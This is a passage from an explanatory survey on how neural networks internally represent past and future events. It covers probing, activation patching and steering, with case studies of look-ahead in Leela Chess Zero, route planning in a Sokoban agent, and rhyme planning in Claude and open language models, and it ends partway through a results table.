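# What a Learned World Model Represents About Past and Future Events

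## What it means for a network to represent another time

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. The trained network takes an input, passes it through a series of layers and produces an output. The numbers it computes along the way can carry information about times other than the present. A chess network may encode a move it has not yet made, and a language model may encode the year in which a president took office. The study of such states belongs mainly to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by examining its internal computations. It also draws on the philosophy of mind, since philosophers have long asked what makes one thing stand for another.

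A representation of a future event is a present state built from information already available, as Sion (2026) stresses in *Before the Choice*, so it doesn't require the future to act on the past. It is hard to tell from a state's numerical values alone that it represents another time, and also hard to tell whether the network uses it.

### Reading activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of some thousands of numbers for each token position. The vector at a given layer and position is the activation, or internal state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum:

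activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the information already at the current position. Since each layer adds to the vector, information added by an early layer can persist to the last one.

Single numbers in the vector seldom have a clear meaning. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of the numbers that grow when the concept is present, though Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples. The most common tool, the linear probe, relies on such directions. A researcher runs the network on many inputs for which some property is known (whether a square on a board is empty, say), saves the activations and fits a weighted sum that predicts the property from them. Fitting the probe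 doesn't change the network. If the probe also predicts the property on new inputs, the property is decodable.

A probe with enough capacity can succeed by working out the property for itself from whatever trace of the input survives in the activation. Accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with a declared control, as *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the consensus, and a probe's failure is weak evidence that the property is absent. The standard control scrambles the labels. If a probe does as well on scrambled labels as on true ones, its score comes from its own capacity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that on a task about the colours of objects, probes of one Llama model had the right answer among their ten best guesses 82% of the time, but the control reached 88%. The control matched or beat the real probe on this task in all six models. On hypernyms, the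 category words for things, the real probes of two Gemma models reached at least 93% and the controls at most 20%.

Another way of reading an activation, the logit lens, needs no training. A language model ends with a matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to an activation from a middle layer. *U-Space* (2026) explains that this amounts to assuming the remaining layers change nothing. The Jacobian lens replaces this assumption with an estimate of what the remaining layers do on average. It also counts effects on outputs at later positions, according to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), so it can reveal words that the model is not about to write but has become more likely to write later.

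### Changing activations

All these methods show what someone can read from a state, but not whether the network uses that information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) documents how much the two can differ. In Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe could distinguish two kinds of task at every layer, because one used words like "left" and "right" and the other used words like "True" and "False". Intervention, however, had its largest effect at the fifth layer. In another model, BAGEL, the information was readable only in certain layers, and pushing along the corresponding direction had no effect.

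Activation patching is the main test of whether a network uses the information it represents. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in some chosen respect and copies an activation from one run into the other. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the best-known case, an experiment by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answers "Paris". The experimenters corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations piece by piece. Apart from the last step before the output, certain activations in a middle layer did most to bring "Paris" back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean activations into a corrupted run finds which ones are sufficient to restore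 a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run finds which ones break it. In either case, a null result needs careful interpretation because networks often hold the same information in several places.

A steering vector is a less precise tool, a direction that the researcher adds to the activation to push the output towards some concept. When researchers amplified the activity corresponding to the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, it kept bringing up the bridge. Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not that the network relies on that direction when no one is steering it.

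### Four questions about a state

Suppose that a probe decodes a white knight on f3 from a chess network's internal state. The *content* of that state is what it is about, in this case a knight on f3. Its *time index* is the time the content concerns, which may differ from the time at which the network computes the state. The state has a *use* if changing it changes later computation or behaviour in the way one would expect from its content. Its *status* is whether the network treats the content as observed, recalled, predicted, intended, supposed, fictional or believed.

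Answering one of these questions leaves the next open. Suppose the network, computing at move 10, represents a knight on f3. The knight may be there now, may have left at move 6, or may arrive at move 12. Even if the representation refers to move 12, the network could be choosing its move by some other route, in which case erasing the knight from the activation would not change the move. If erasing it does change the move in the expected direction, the network may have decided to bring the knight to f3, expected an opponent to do so, or examined the line and rejected it, since a rejected line also influences the choice.

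### A point moving along a line

The time index is the easiest of the four to misread, because the researcher chooses what a probe has to predict. Take a world that consists of one point moving at constant velocity, and a network whose internal state holds two numbers, position 3 and velocity 2. Both are facts about the present. In this world the position *k* steps from now follows a simple rule:

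position in *k* steps = position now + *k* × velocity

A linear probe trained to predict the position five steps later will learn the weights 1 for position and 5 for velocity. For a point at position 3 with velocity 2, it returns 1 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 13, which is exactly right, as it will be for every other starting point. A probe with weights 1 and −5 returns −7, the position five steps earlier. Position and velocity determine the entire trajectory in both directions, but the network stores only those two numbers, and the probe does the multiplication that gives the past or future position.

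Even the two numbers may come from the input rather than from the network's computation. If the input was the last two positions, 1 and 3, their difference is the velocity, and 6 × 3 − 5 × 1 = 13 gives the future position directly. A decoder of this kind, which uses only the prompt or other easy cues and never the activations, is a reconstruction baseline. Sion requires such baselines for any claim that a language model represents a path it did not choose. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a more general warning based on a theorem by Floris Takens. Under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of one quantity from a smoothly changing system with *n* dimensions contain a faithful, if distorted, copy of the system's full state. A network trained on such readings may therefore appear to have discovered the hidden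 system when the data already contained it.

In predictable worlds, then, the future is easy to decode. It becomes harder when the motion is no longer linear. If a wall at position 10 makes the point rebound, its next five positions are 5, 7, 9, 9 and 7, but the old probe still returns 13. A linear probe that returned 7, and was also right for other starting points near the wall, would be much better evidence that the network represents the future position. No fixed weighting of position and velocity gives those answers, so the network must have computed something that depends on the rebound. If the outcome depends on a future coin toss, no probe can predict it better than the coin's odds allow.

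Intervention also helps when a probe could calculate the later position from the current state. Suppose a second network plays a game in which it must move a paddle to meet the point, and its state holds the point's position (3), velocity (2) and later position (13). A probe could get the later position from the third number or from the other two, and we could not tell which from its accuracy. Suppose we then change the 13 to 20 and leave the other numbers alone. If the paddle goes to 20, the network had stored a forecast and was using it. If the paddle still goes to 13, the network either was not using the stored number or has another copy of it.

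### What counts as a world model

Whether a state that holds a position and a velocity counts as a world model depends on the definition. The idea is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and use it to try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Current definitions differ on whether trying out alternatives is essential.

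Li and colleagues say a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its activations onto a simplified state of the world. The network does not have to simulate anything. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input, which disqualifies the two positions above. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the output, which excludes cases such as a network that represents the sentiment of a text because it was trained to report it. It is "causal" if the represented state determines some aspect of what the network does. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero produced negative text,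 and fixing it at one produced positive text.

Other definitions require the network to model change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, and *WorldFoundry* (2026) requires state inference, forward simulation and a response to actions. In the example of the moving point, the network, not the probe, must contain the rule that adds velocity to position. The network could then use each prediction as the next starting point and produce the rollout 5, 7, 9, 11, 13. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and adopts a definition that covers both views. It includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

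*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* summarises a scheme by Jacob Andreas of MIT that avoids some of this by ranking models by the questions they help to answer. A look-up table answers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, does show where they will be, and a gravitational simulator can also show what would happen if the Sun's mass rose by five percent. Andreas adds that one must ask how much work a model leaves to its user. In the case of the moving point, that work goes unnoticed. The network supplies something like a map with the velocity marked on it, and the probe, as the map's user, applies the law of motion.

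Good performance does not show which kind of model a network has, or whether it has one. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. The narrow definition is more useful for questions about time because it separates the representation of a state from the process that carries the state forward, and a network can have the representation without the process.

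### The attitude taken to a proposition

Even a network with a full simulator may run it on states that it does not treat as real. This is the question of status, and Chalmers supplies the vocabulary for it. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain today, and a propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. Someone may believe that it will rain, have a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.25 that it will, or intend to eat lunch soon. They may also suppose that it is raining, without believing it, to work out that the match would then be cancelled. Chalmers calls the attempt to recover such attitudes from a system's workings propositional interpretability, and argues that finding the active concepts is not enough. The concepts of killing and of humans are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", and a system that believes an earthquake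 has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as a goal.

Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which need not be. A network would encode the first kind in its activations and the second in its weights. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A language model may likewise store a fact about the past in its weights and not encode it in its activations until a prompt makes it relevant. Chalmers also records attitudes in a format from the philosopher David Lewis: a person believes or desires, to some degree, at time *t*, a given proposition. Here *t* is the time when the person holds the attitude. The proposition may concern a different time, so a complete record must include both.

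Whether a network has beliefs in the ordinary sense is controversial. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. For example, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. Separate tests are needed to decide whether a state in a network counts as a belief in the ordinary sense. Training a probe requires knowing which propositions are true, which suits belief-like states, but it is not obvious how to obtain the corresponding labels for goals or suppositions. The engineering term "belief state" refers to a probability distribution over the possible present states of an environment, which is closer to credence than to belief.

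Psychology divides attitudes to the future more finely. Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter (2016), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking*, distinguish four modes. Simulation is constructing a detailed mental representation of the future. Prediction is estimating how likely an outcome is, or how one will react to it. Intention is setting a goal, and planning is identifying and organising the steps towards one. All four can have the same content. For example, a person can picture a dinner on Friday, judge it unlikely to happen, resolve to hold it anyway and work out when to buy the food.

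Each mode can also be more episodic, concerning a specific event in one's own life, or more semantic, concerning the general state of the world. Evidence from brain injury gives this distinction some support. One amnesic patient could not reliably say what he might do in the future but could still discuss problems the world might face, such as global warming. But brain imaging shows a striking overlap between remembering past events and imagining future ones. Activity in the shared regions does not by itself show whether a person is remembering a dinner or imagining one. Probing a network raises much the same problem.

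The taxonomy describes people, and only its functional part carries over to networks. That part suggests an experiment in which we alter a network's state and see whether the event it represents changes. Altering a forecast of tomorrow's weather does not change the weather, but altering an intention should change the intended event. This distinction is fairly clear for a network that predicts an outside world, but much less clear for one that plays its own moves or writes its own text, because a state that forecasts the next output may also cause it.

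## Chess and Sokoban networks that encode future moves

Board games are useful for studying this unclear case because the rules fix what can happen next and researchers can usually work out the best move. Two networks have received particularly close study, one that plays chess and one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody programmed either network to look ahead, yet both contain states that concern moves several turns away, and changing those states changes how the networks play. It is harder to establish whether the states are forecasts, intentions or calculations about what would follow from a move.

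### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program, which explores many continuations before the engine moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the policy network, which takes one position and gives every legal move a probability. Without search, any look-ahead has to happen in a single pass through the network's 15 layers. The network is still strong, and a bot that runs a slightly smaller version without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

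The network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activation at every layer. It scores a move using only the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store later moves in the same places. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's next.

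Many positions can be solved with a rule of thumb, without look-ahead, so the researchers filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, for difficult ones. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller chess network gave any of the player's correct moves more than 10% probability. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the selection. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones.

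Activation patching also needs a second, slightly different position for each puzzle. The researchers generated candidates by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the smaller, weaker network, so that the change mattered for reasons the weaker network did not detect. Then they copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the winning move's log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

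In early layers, the altered square mattered most because the two inputs differed only there. In late layers, the target square of the first move mattered most because the output depends on it directly. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move, h4 in the example, mattered most. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares averaged 0.55.

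Information stored at h4 can influence the knight's move only if it reaches g6. Attention heads, the units within a layer that carry information between positions, can move it there, and one head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, stood out. Its attention pattern contains 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the single weight through which the first target square receives information from the third lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time". This refers to time in the imagined game, since the network computes all of this in one pass over the present board.

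Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, with 22 of the 360 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square. In the example, this would prevent the rook heads from registering what a rook on h4 would attack. They tested puzzles with lines longer than three moves, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to work out the consequences of having a piece on a square before the piece gets there.

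Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move. Its form imitates the way an attention head compares two squares:

score of square *y* = (*U* × activation at *y*) · (*V* × activation at the first move's target) + constant

Here *U* and *V* are matrices learned in training, and the probe picks the square with the highest score. After layer 12 it found the third move's target with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network reached 15%. The random copy still carries information about the board, so the comparison shows that a probe this simple cannot easily compute the line from that information. A full reconstruction baseline would instead give a more capable decoder the board and the first move, and it might do well on lines as forced as these. The evidence that Leela uses the later move comes from the patching and the attention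 weights, which do not depend on the probe.

### Later evidence on Leela

Jenner and colleagues tested one line of play, three moves deep, in puzzles that Leela solves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested longer lines. Patching activations on the target square of the fifth move affected which first move the network chose in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move, which is Leela's own fourth, had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one on a random network. The signal fades out at the seventh move, so "seven moves ahead" overstates how far the network can reliably look ahead.

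Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the line of play. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first target square and Leela's next move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 is also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active in other lines. L12H12 responds to a similar pattern whether it occurs at moves one to three or at moves three to five. This looks more like a procedure that the network can reuse than a collection of memorised patterns, although the differences between lines might suggest the latter. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

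Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, a question that Jenner and colleagues had left open. The test needed positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and predicted with high confidence how each line would continue. Only about 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as expected if each line's later move supports its own first move and the two first moves compete. The effects were modest and differed between types of puzzle, but they extend the original claim from following one line to comparing two.

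The most serious qualification is that look-ahead may not determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move each layer ranked highest. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first, but the full network plays a different one. Using selection criteria like those of the original study, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

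Look-ahead still seems to work in these positions, since the original tests gave similar results on them. Patching the third move's target square again had an outsized effect, and probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network seems to give other considerations more weight than the result of its look-ahead. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Measurements using a conventional chess program's scoring terms showed that the late layers shift towards moves that keep the player's own king safe and reduce the opponent's threats.

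To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while steering in random directions helped much less. However, on a more general set of puzzles, the network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had previously got right, so the steering must do more than restore suppressed answers. It favours aggressive moves in general, and the solutions to chess puzzles tend to be aggressive. The result supports the idea that a learned preference for safety is an important cause of the failures, though 71.7% probably overstates the share caused by that preference alone.

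Leela's policy network was not trained to make these mistakes. It learns to match the results of the engine's search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. The override seems to be a learned tendency that works in ordinary games but fails in rare positions. Jenner and colleagues' finding that look-ahead influences the network's choice still holds, but it does not imply that a line found by look-ahead decides the move.

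### Reading future moves in a Sokoban agent

A Sokoban player pushes boxes onto goal squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four goals. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, from rewards for what its actions achieved. The training was "model-free", meaning that the designers gave the network no separate component for predicting what its actions would do. The trained network solves 97.3% of new levels.

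The design, called DRC, suits this kind of study. The agent's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates this memory three times before every action, in steps called ticks. The memory carries over from one action to the next, so a route the network works out early can still be stored when the agent follows it.

Bush and colleagues defined two properties for each square. The *agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property takes the value up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event won't happen again before the level ends. For example, if the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then one up, the box push direction is "right" for the box's present square and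 the next one, and "up" for the square after that. Once the box has left a square, the label changes to the direction of the next push from there, or to "never". The researchers can assign the labels only after the level ends, based on what the agent did.

These labels describe what will next happen at a square, but not when. Bush and colleagues also tested for a more natural-looking code, in which the network would represent its action at each of the next ten steps. Probes for those actions took a layer's entire memory as input and had 10,240 weights each, but they only narrowly beat a baseline that took the board as input. The agent seems to store its plan more as directions attached to squares than as a sequence of timed actions.

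The main probes are much smaller. Each reads the 32 numbers at one square and chooses among five labels, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The baseline is the same kind of probe, but it reads the original observation of the square, which shows only what is there, such as a wall, a box or the agent. Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. For the four directions of a box push, the second-layer probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93. The baseline scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the other three.

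That baseline is easy to beat, since one square's contents are little help in predicting where boxes will go. With a three-by-three patch of squares as input, the baseline rises to about 0.4 for each direction, while the probes on the memory improve very little. The arrows are therefore stored square by square in the memory and are not just visible in the local input. A decoder that could solve Sokoban levels would presumably predict many of the arrows from the board alone, so the probes' accuracy is not enough to show that the agent has a plan. Watching the arrows change and changing them deliberately provide better evidence.

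### How a route forms and changes

When Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows after successive ticks, they saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from goals until the two met. Several routes could grow at once, and some early ones would have failed. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its goal. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced those arrows. In other levels, the network initially routed two boxes to the same goal, then redirected one.

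These examples were selected, but a measurement over 1,000 levels gave consistent results. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 ticks before it could act. Over those ticks, the arrows increasingly matched its later behaviour. In another test, the tempting first push put a box on a nearby goal but blocked a corridor that had another box at its end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. A search that extends a route by a few squares per tick would behave this way.

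Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the mechanism behind much of this in a similar agent. The network holds 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. They identified channels that each stand for movement in one direction, so they could read the route without a probe. The network's weights extend an active route one square at a time and can also turn it. A wall or other obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes for the same box remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

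The network depends heavily on the values stored in these channels. Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly wiped the 59 channels that hold routes, leaving the network free to recompute their values from the current observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference. When two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, and only then does the second push appear in a short-term channel. The map of arrows therefore contains some information about the order of moves, though it doesn't specify when each will happen.

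### Changing the route

If the arrows guide the agent, changing them should change where it goes. Bush and colleagues tested this on levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. To insert an arrow at a square, they took the weights a probe had learned for the chosen label and added them to the memory at that square as a steering vector. They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added one arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had made that first move. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own path and 200 to test the path of a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

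| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeed surprisingly often and their results vary widely, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is only moderate evidence. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses the arrows. In the examples the researchers decoded, they had marked only the beginning of the long route, and the rest of the map changed as the network filled in the remainder.

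A variant of the experiment altered a later step to change an earlier one. It used 200 blocked-corridor levels in which the agent, without extra time, always made the tempting push and failed. The researchers inserted an arrow for the agent's later step into the corridor and left the arrows for the box in front of it unchanged. Doing this in the second layer was highly successful at making the agent push the box aside and finish the level. Leela's third move influences its first in much the same way.

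Taufeeque and colleagues caution that probes can give weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. They measured how often an edit made the agent take a chosen alternative as its next action. Their direct edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movements and 53.2% for the agent's own movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on earlier probes. The rates for the agent's movements are low partly because the channels for those movements matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues' much higher rates come from levels designed to offer two clear paths, so they show that the arrows can steer the agent, but not how often the arrows determine its next action in ordinary play.

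### Forecast, intention or conditional calculation

A network state that encodes a later move could be at least three things: a forecast, an intention, or a conditional calculation. A forecast is wrong if the move isn't played, whereas an intention helps cause the move. A conditional calculation represents what would follow if certain moves were played first, and the network may make one without expecting or intending any of those moves.

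For Leela, the last reading fits best. The line in a puzzle is conditional on good play by both sides. For example, if the knight goes to g6 and the pawn takes it, the rook can give mate on h4. The network can't carry a plan to play the rook move from one turn to the next, because the version that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current board and keeps no memory between moves. After the capture, it has to compute the mate again. The full line is also not an explicit rollout, since the network never outputs the intermediate boards and feeds them back in.

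Forgotten puzzles make the case stronger. In them the network encodes the third move of a line that it then declines to start. As a forecast of the game, that state would be wrong, and as an intention it would be idle. As a conditional calculation it is correct. Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles in which Leela, once the earlier moves of the line were on the board, gave each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability. Cruz's positions with two competing lines point the same way, because Leela cannot play both first moves. (Whether language models also represent actions they do not choose is a separate question, which needs stricter baselines.)

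Cruz's probes could detect the opponent's reply, but patching its square had no clear effect of its own in either study. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best answer leaves the first move just as good. The second explanation is consistent with a conditional calculation, in which a move that works against the best defence also works against a worse one, but it does not prove that the network does this calculation. Because the selected puzzles had best replies that were easy to predict, a forecast of what the opponent will do and a calculation of what the opponent should do would normally give the same square. Testing positions in which the likely reply is a mistake would distinguish the two.

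The Sokoban agent is different because the researchers labelled its states with what it later did. A probe trained on such labels will seem to read forecasts or intentions, whatever the states represent. Intervening to change the arrows sends the agent down another path, which rules out a forecast that plays no part in choosing actions. The arrows could still be a forecast that helps cause the behaviour it predicts, which is hard to distinguish from an intention. It is similarly hard to tell whether a rhyme word that a language model encodes before writing the line is a forecast or an intention.

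Some of the evidence favours intention more specifically. The agent's memory keeps a route from one action to the next, and the long-term channels store a push until it is due. Bush and colleagues also removed walls in the middle of a level, which opened shorter routes. The arrows switched to the shorter route in some cases but stayed as they were in others. The researchers conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. Keeping a settled route after a better one appears is typical of an intention, but a search that missed the change would look the same. It is also unclear how firmly the agent holds to an inserted route. The researchers blocked the short route again at every step, and without this repeated blocking the agent took the long route less often, especially when the path was its own.

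The revisions fit intention less well. An arrow that appears at the first tick and vanishes by the fourth might be an intention that the agent abandoned, but the network had barely begun to check whether the route would work. When two routes for one box are active at once, the agent cannot follow both, so at least one is only a candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the channels conditionally, with a high value at a square meaning that when a box is there, the agent will push it in the channel's direction. They also compare the values to estimates of how good each push would be, which would make an early arrow closer to an assessment of a push than a decision to make it.

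Bush and colleagues even found routes on boards with no agent. The arrows still linked boxes to goals, though in some levels they later faded. Without an agent the pushes could not happen, so the arrows could be neither a correct forecast nor an intention the network could carry out. The conditional reading is still possible, but so is a simpler explanation, that the network was running its usual computation on a kind of board that was absent from its training.

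An arrow's role probably changes as the network computes. At first it marks part of a possible route from a box to a goal. If that route passes the checks and wins out over other routes, the arrow comes to guide the agent as an intention would. The probes' output is the same at both stages because their labels distinguish directions, not degrees of commitment. A more informative probe would be trained to separate the arrows the agent will keep from those it will drop, comparing arrows at the same tick.

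## Rhyme words encoded before the line is written

A language model writing a rhyming couplet has to end the second line with a word that makes sense and rhymes with the end of the first. Because it writes one token at a time, it could wait until the end of the line to find a rhyme. It could also choose the rhyme first and write the line towards it, much as a later move shapes an earlier one in the chess and Sokoban networks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence of the second method in one of the company's Claude models. Tests on openly available models have since given mixed results, partly because researchers can sometimes read a rhyme from a place where the model doesn't use it.

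### The line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how the model arrived at "rabbit", they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs that approximates their output using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to something people can recognise, such as a particular word. They could then trace which features contributed to a given output.

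The trace led back to the newline token, which comes before any word of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two words that would fit, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later raised the probability of writing "rabbit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features that respond to comparisons.

Since the trace describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the real one. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model could end the line with "a powerful habit", and it no longer wrote "like". The planned word had therefore affected the words leading up to it. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, at one token position at a time. This affected the final word only at the newline. They also injected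 "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

These results show that a word encoded at the newline can shape the whole line, but they don't show how often this happens without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan. "Rabbit" and "habit" were also active together, although the line could end with only one of them, so at that point each was more a candidate than a settled choice.

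### Probing and patching open models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether the newline plays the same role in 14 open models from Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama-3 families. The models range from 0.6 to 70 billion weights. Ma and Rui needed only linear probes and activation patching, not a transcoder.

For the probes, they generated 1,200 couplets with another model, removed each second line and had the model under study write a new one. They trained the probes on 1,000 of the resulting couplets to predict the final word from the activation at a single position, and tested them on the other 200. The final word came eight tokens after the newline on average. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline and at the last word of the first line did much better than probes at positions within the second line, even though those positions are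 closer to the rhyme. The gap in accuracy between the newline and the next token, measured at the layer where it was widest, rose from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, models of up to 8B parameters showed no clear gap, but the largest ones did.

As a control, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on general text to predict the token a fixed distance ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Activations do not usually reveal a specific token that far ahead, so couplets are an exception.

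The control leaves open a simple explanation for the probe's accuracy at the newline. The first line's last word is in the prompt and limits the possible rhymes. If attention copies the sound of "fright" to the newline, a probe there can learn that such couplets often end in "night", even if the model has not chosen a word. A reconstruction baseline given only the first line's last word would measure how much of the accuracy this explains. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline may accumulate such information without the model using it from there, and they used patching to test whether the model does.

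They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. For example, they ran a model on "She felt a sudden sense of fright" but replaced one activation with its counterpart from a run in which the line ended in "fear". The patch succeeded if the second line then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They patched the activation at either the last word or the newline, one layer at a time, and drew 20 samples for each pair.

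In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. At layer 33, where it was most effective, newline patching produced the substituted rhyme in 63% of samples. With only five pairs this figure is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, newline patching had almost no effect at any layer. Patching every layer at once divided the models in the same way, as these rates of substituted rhymes show:

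| Model | Patching the first line's last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
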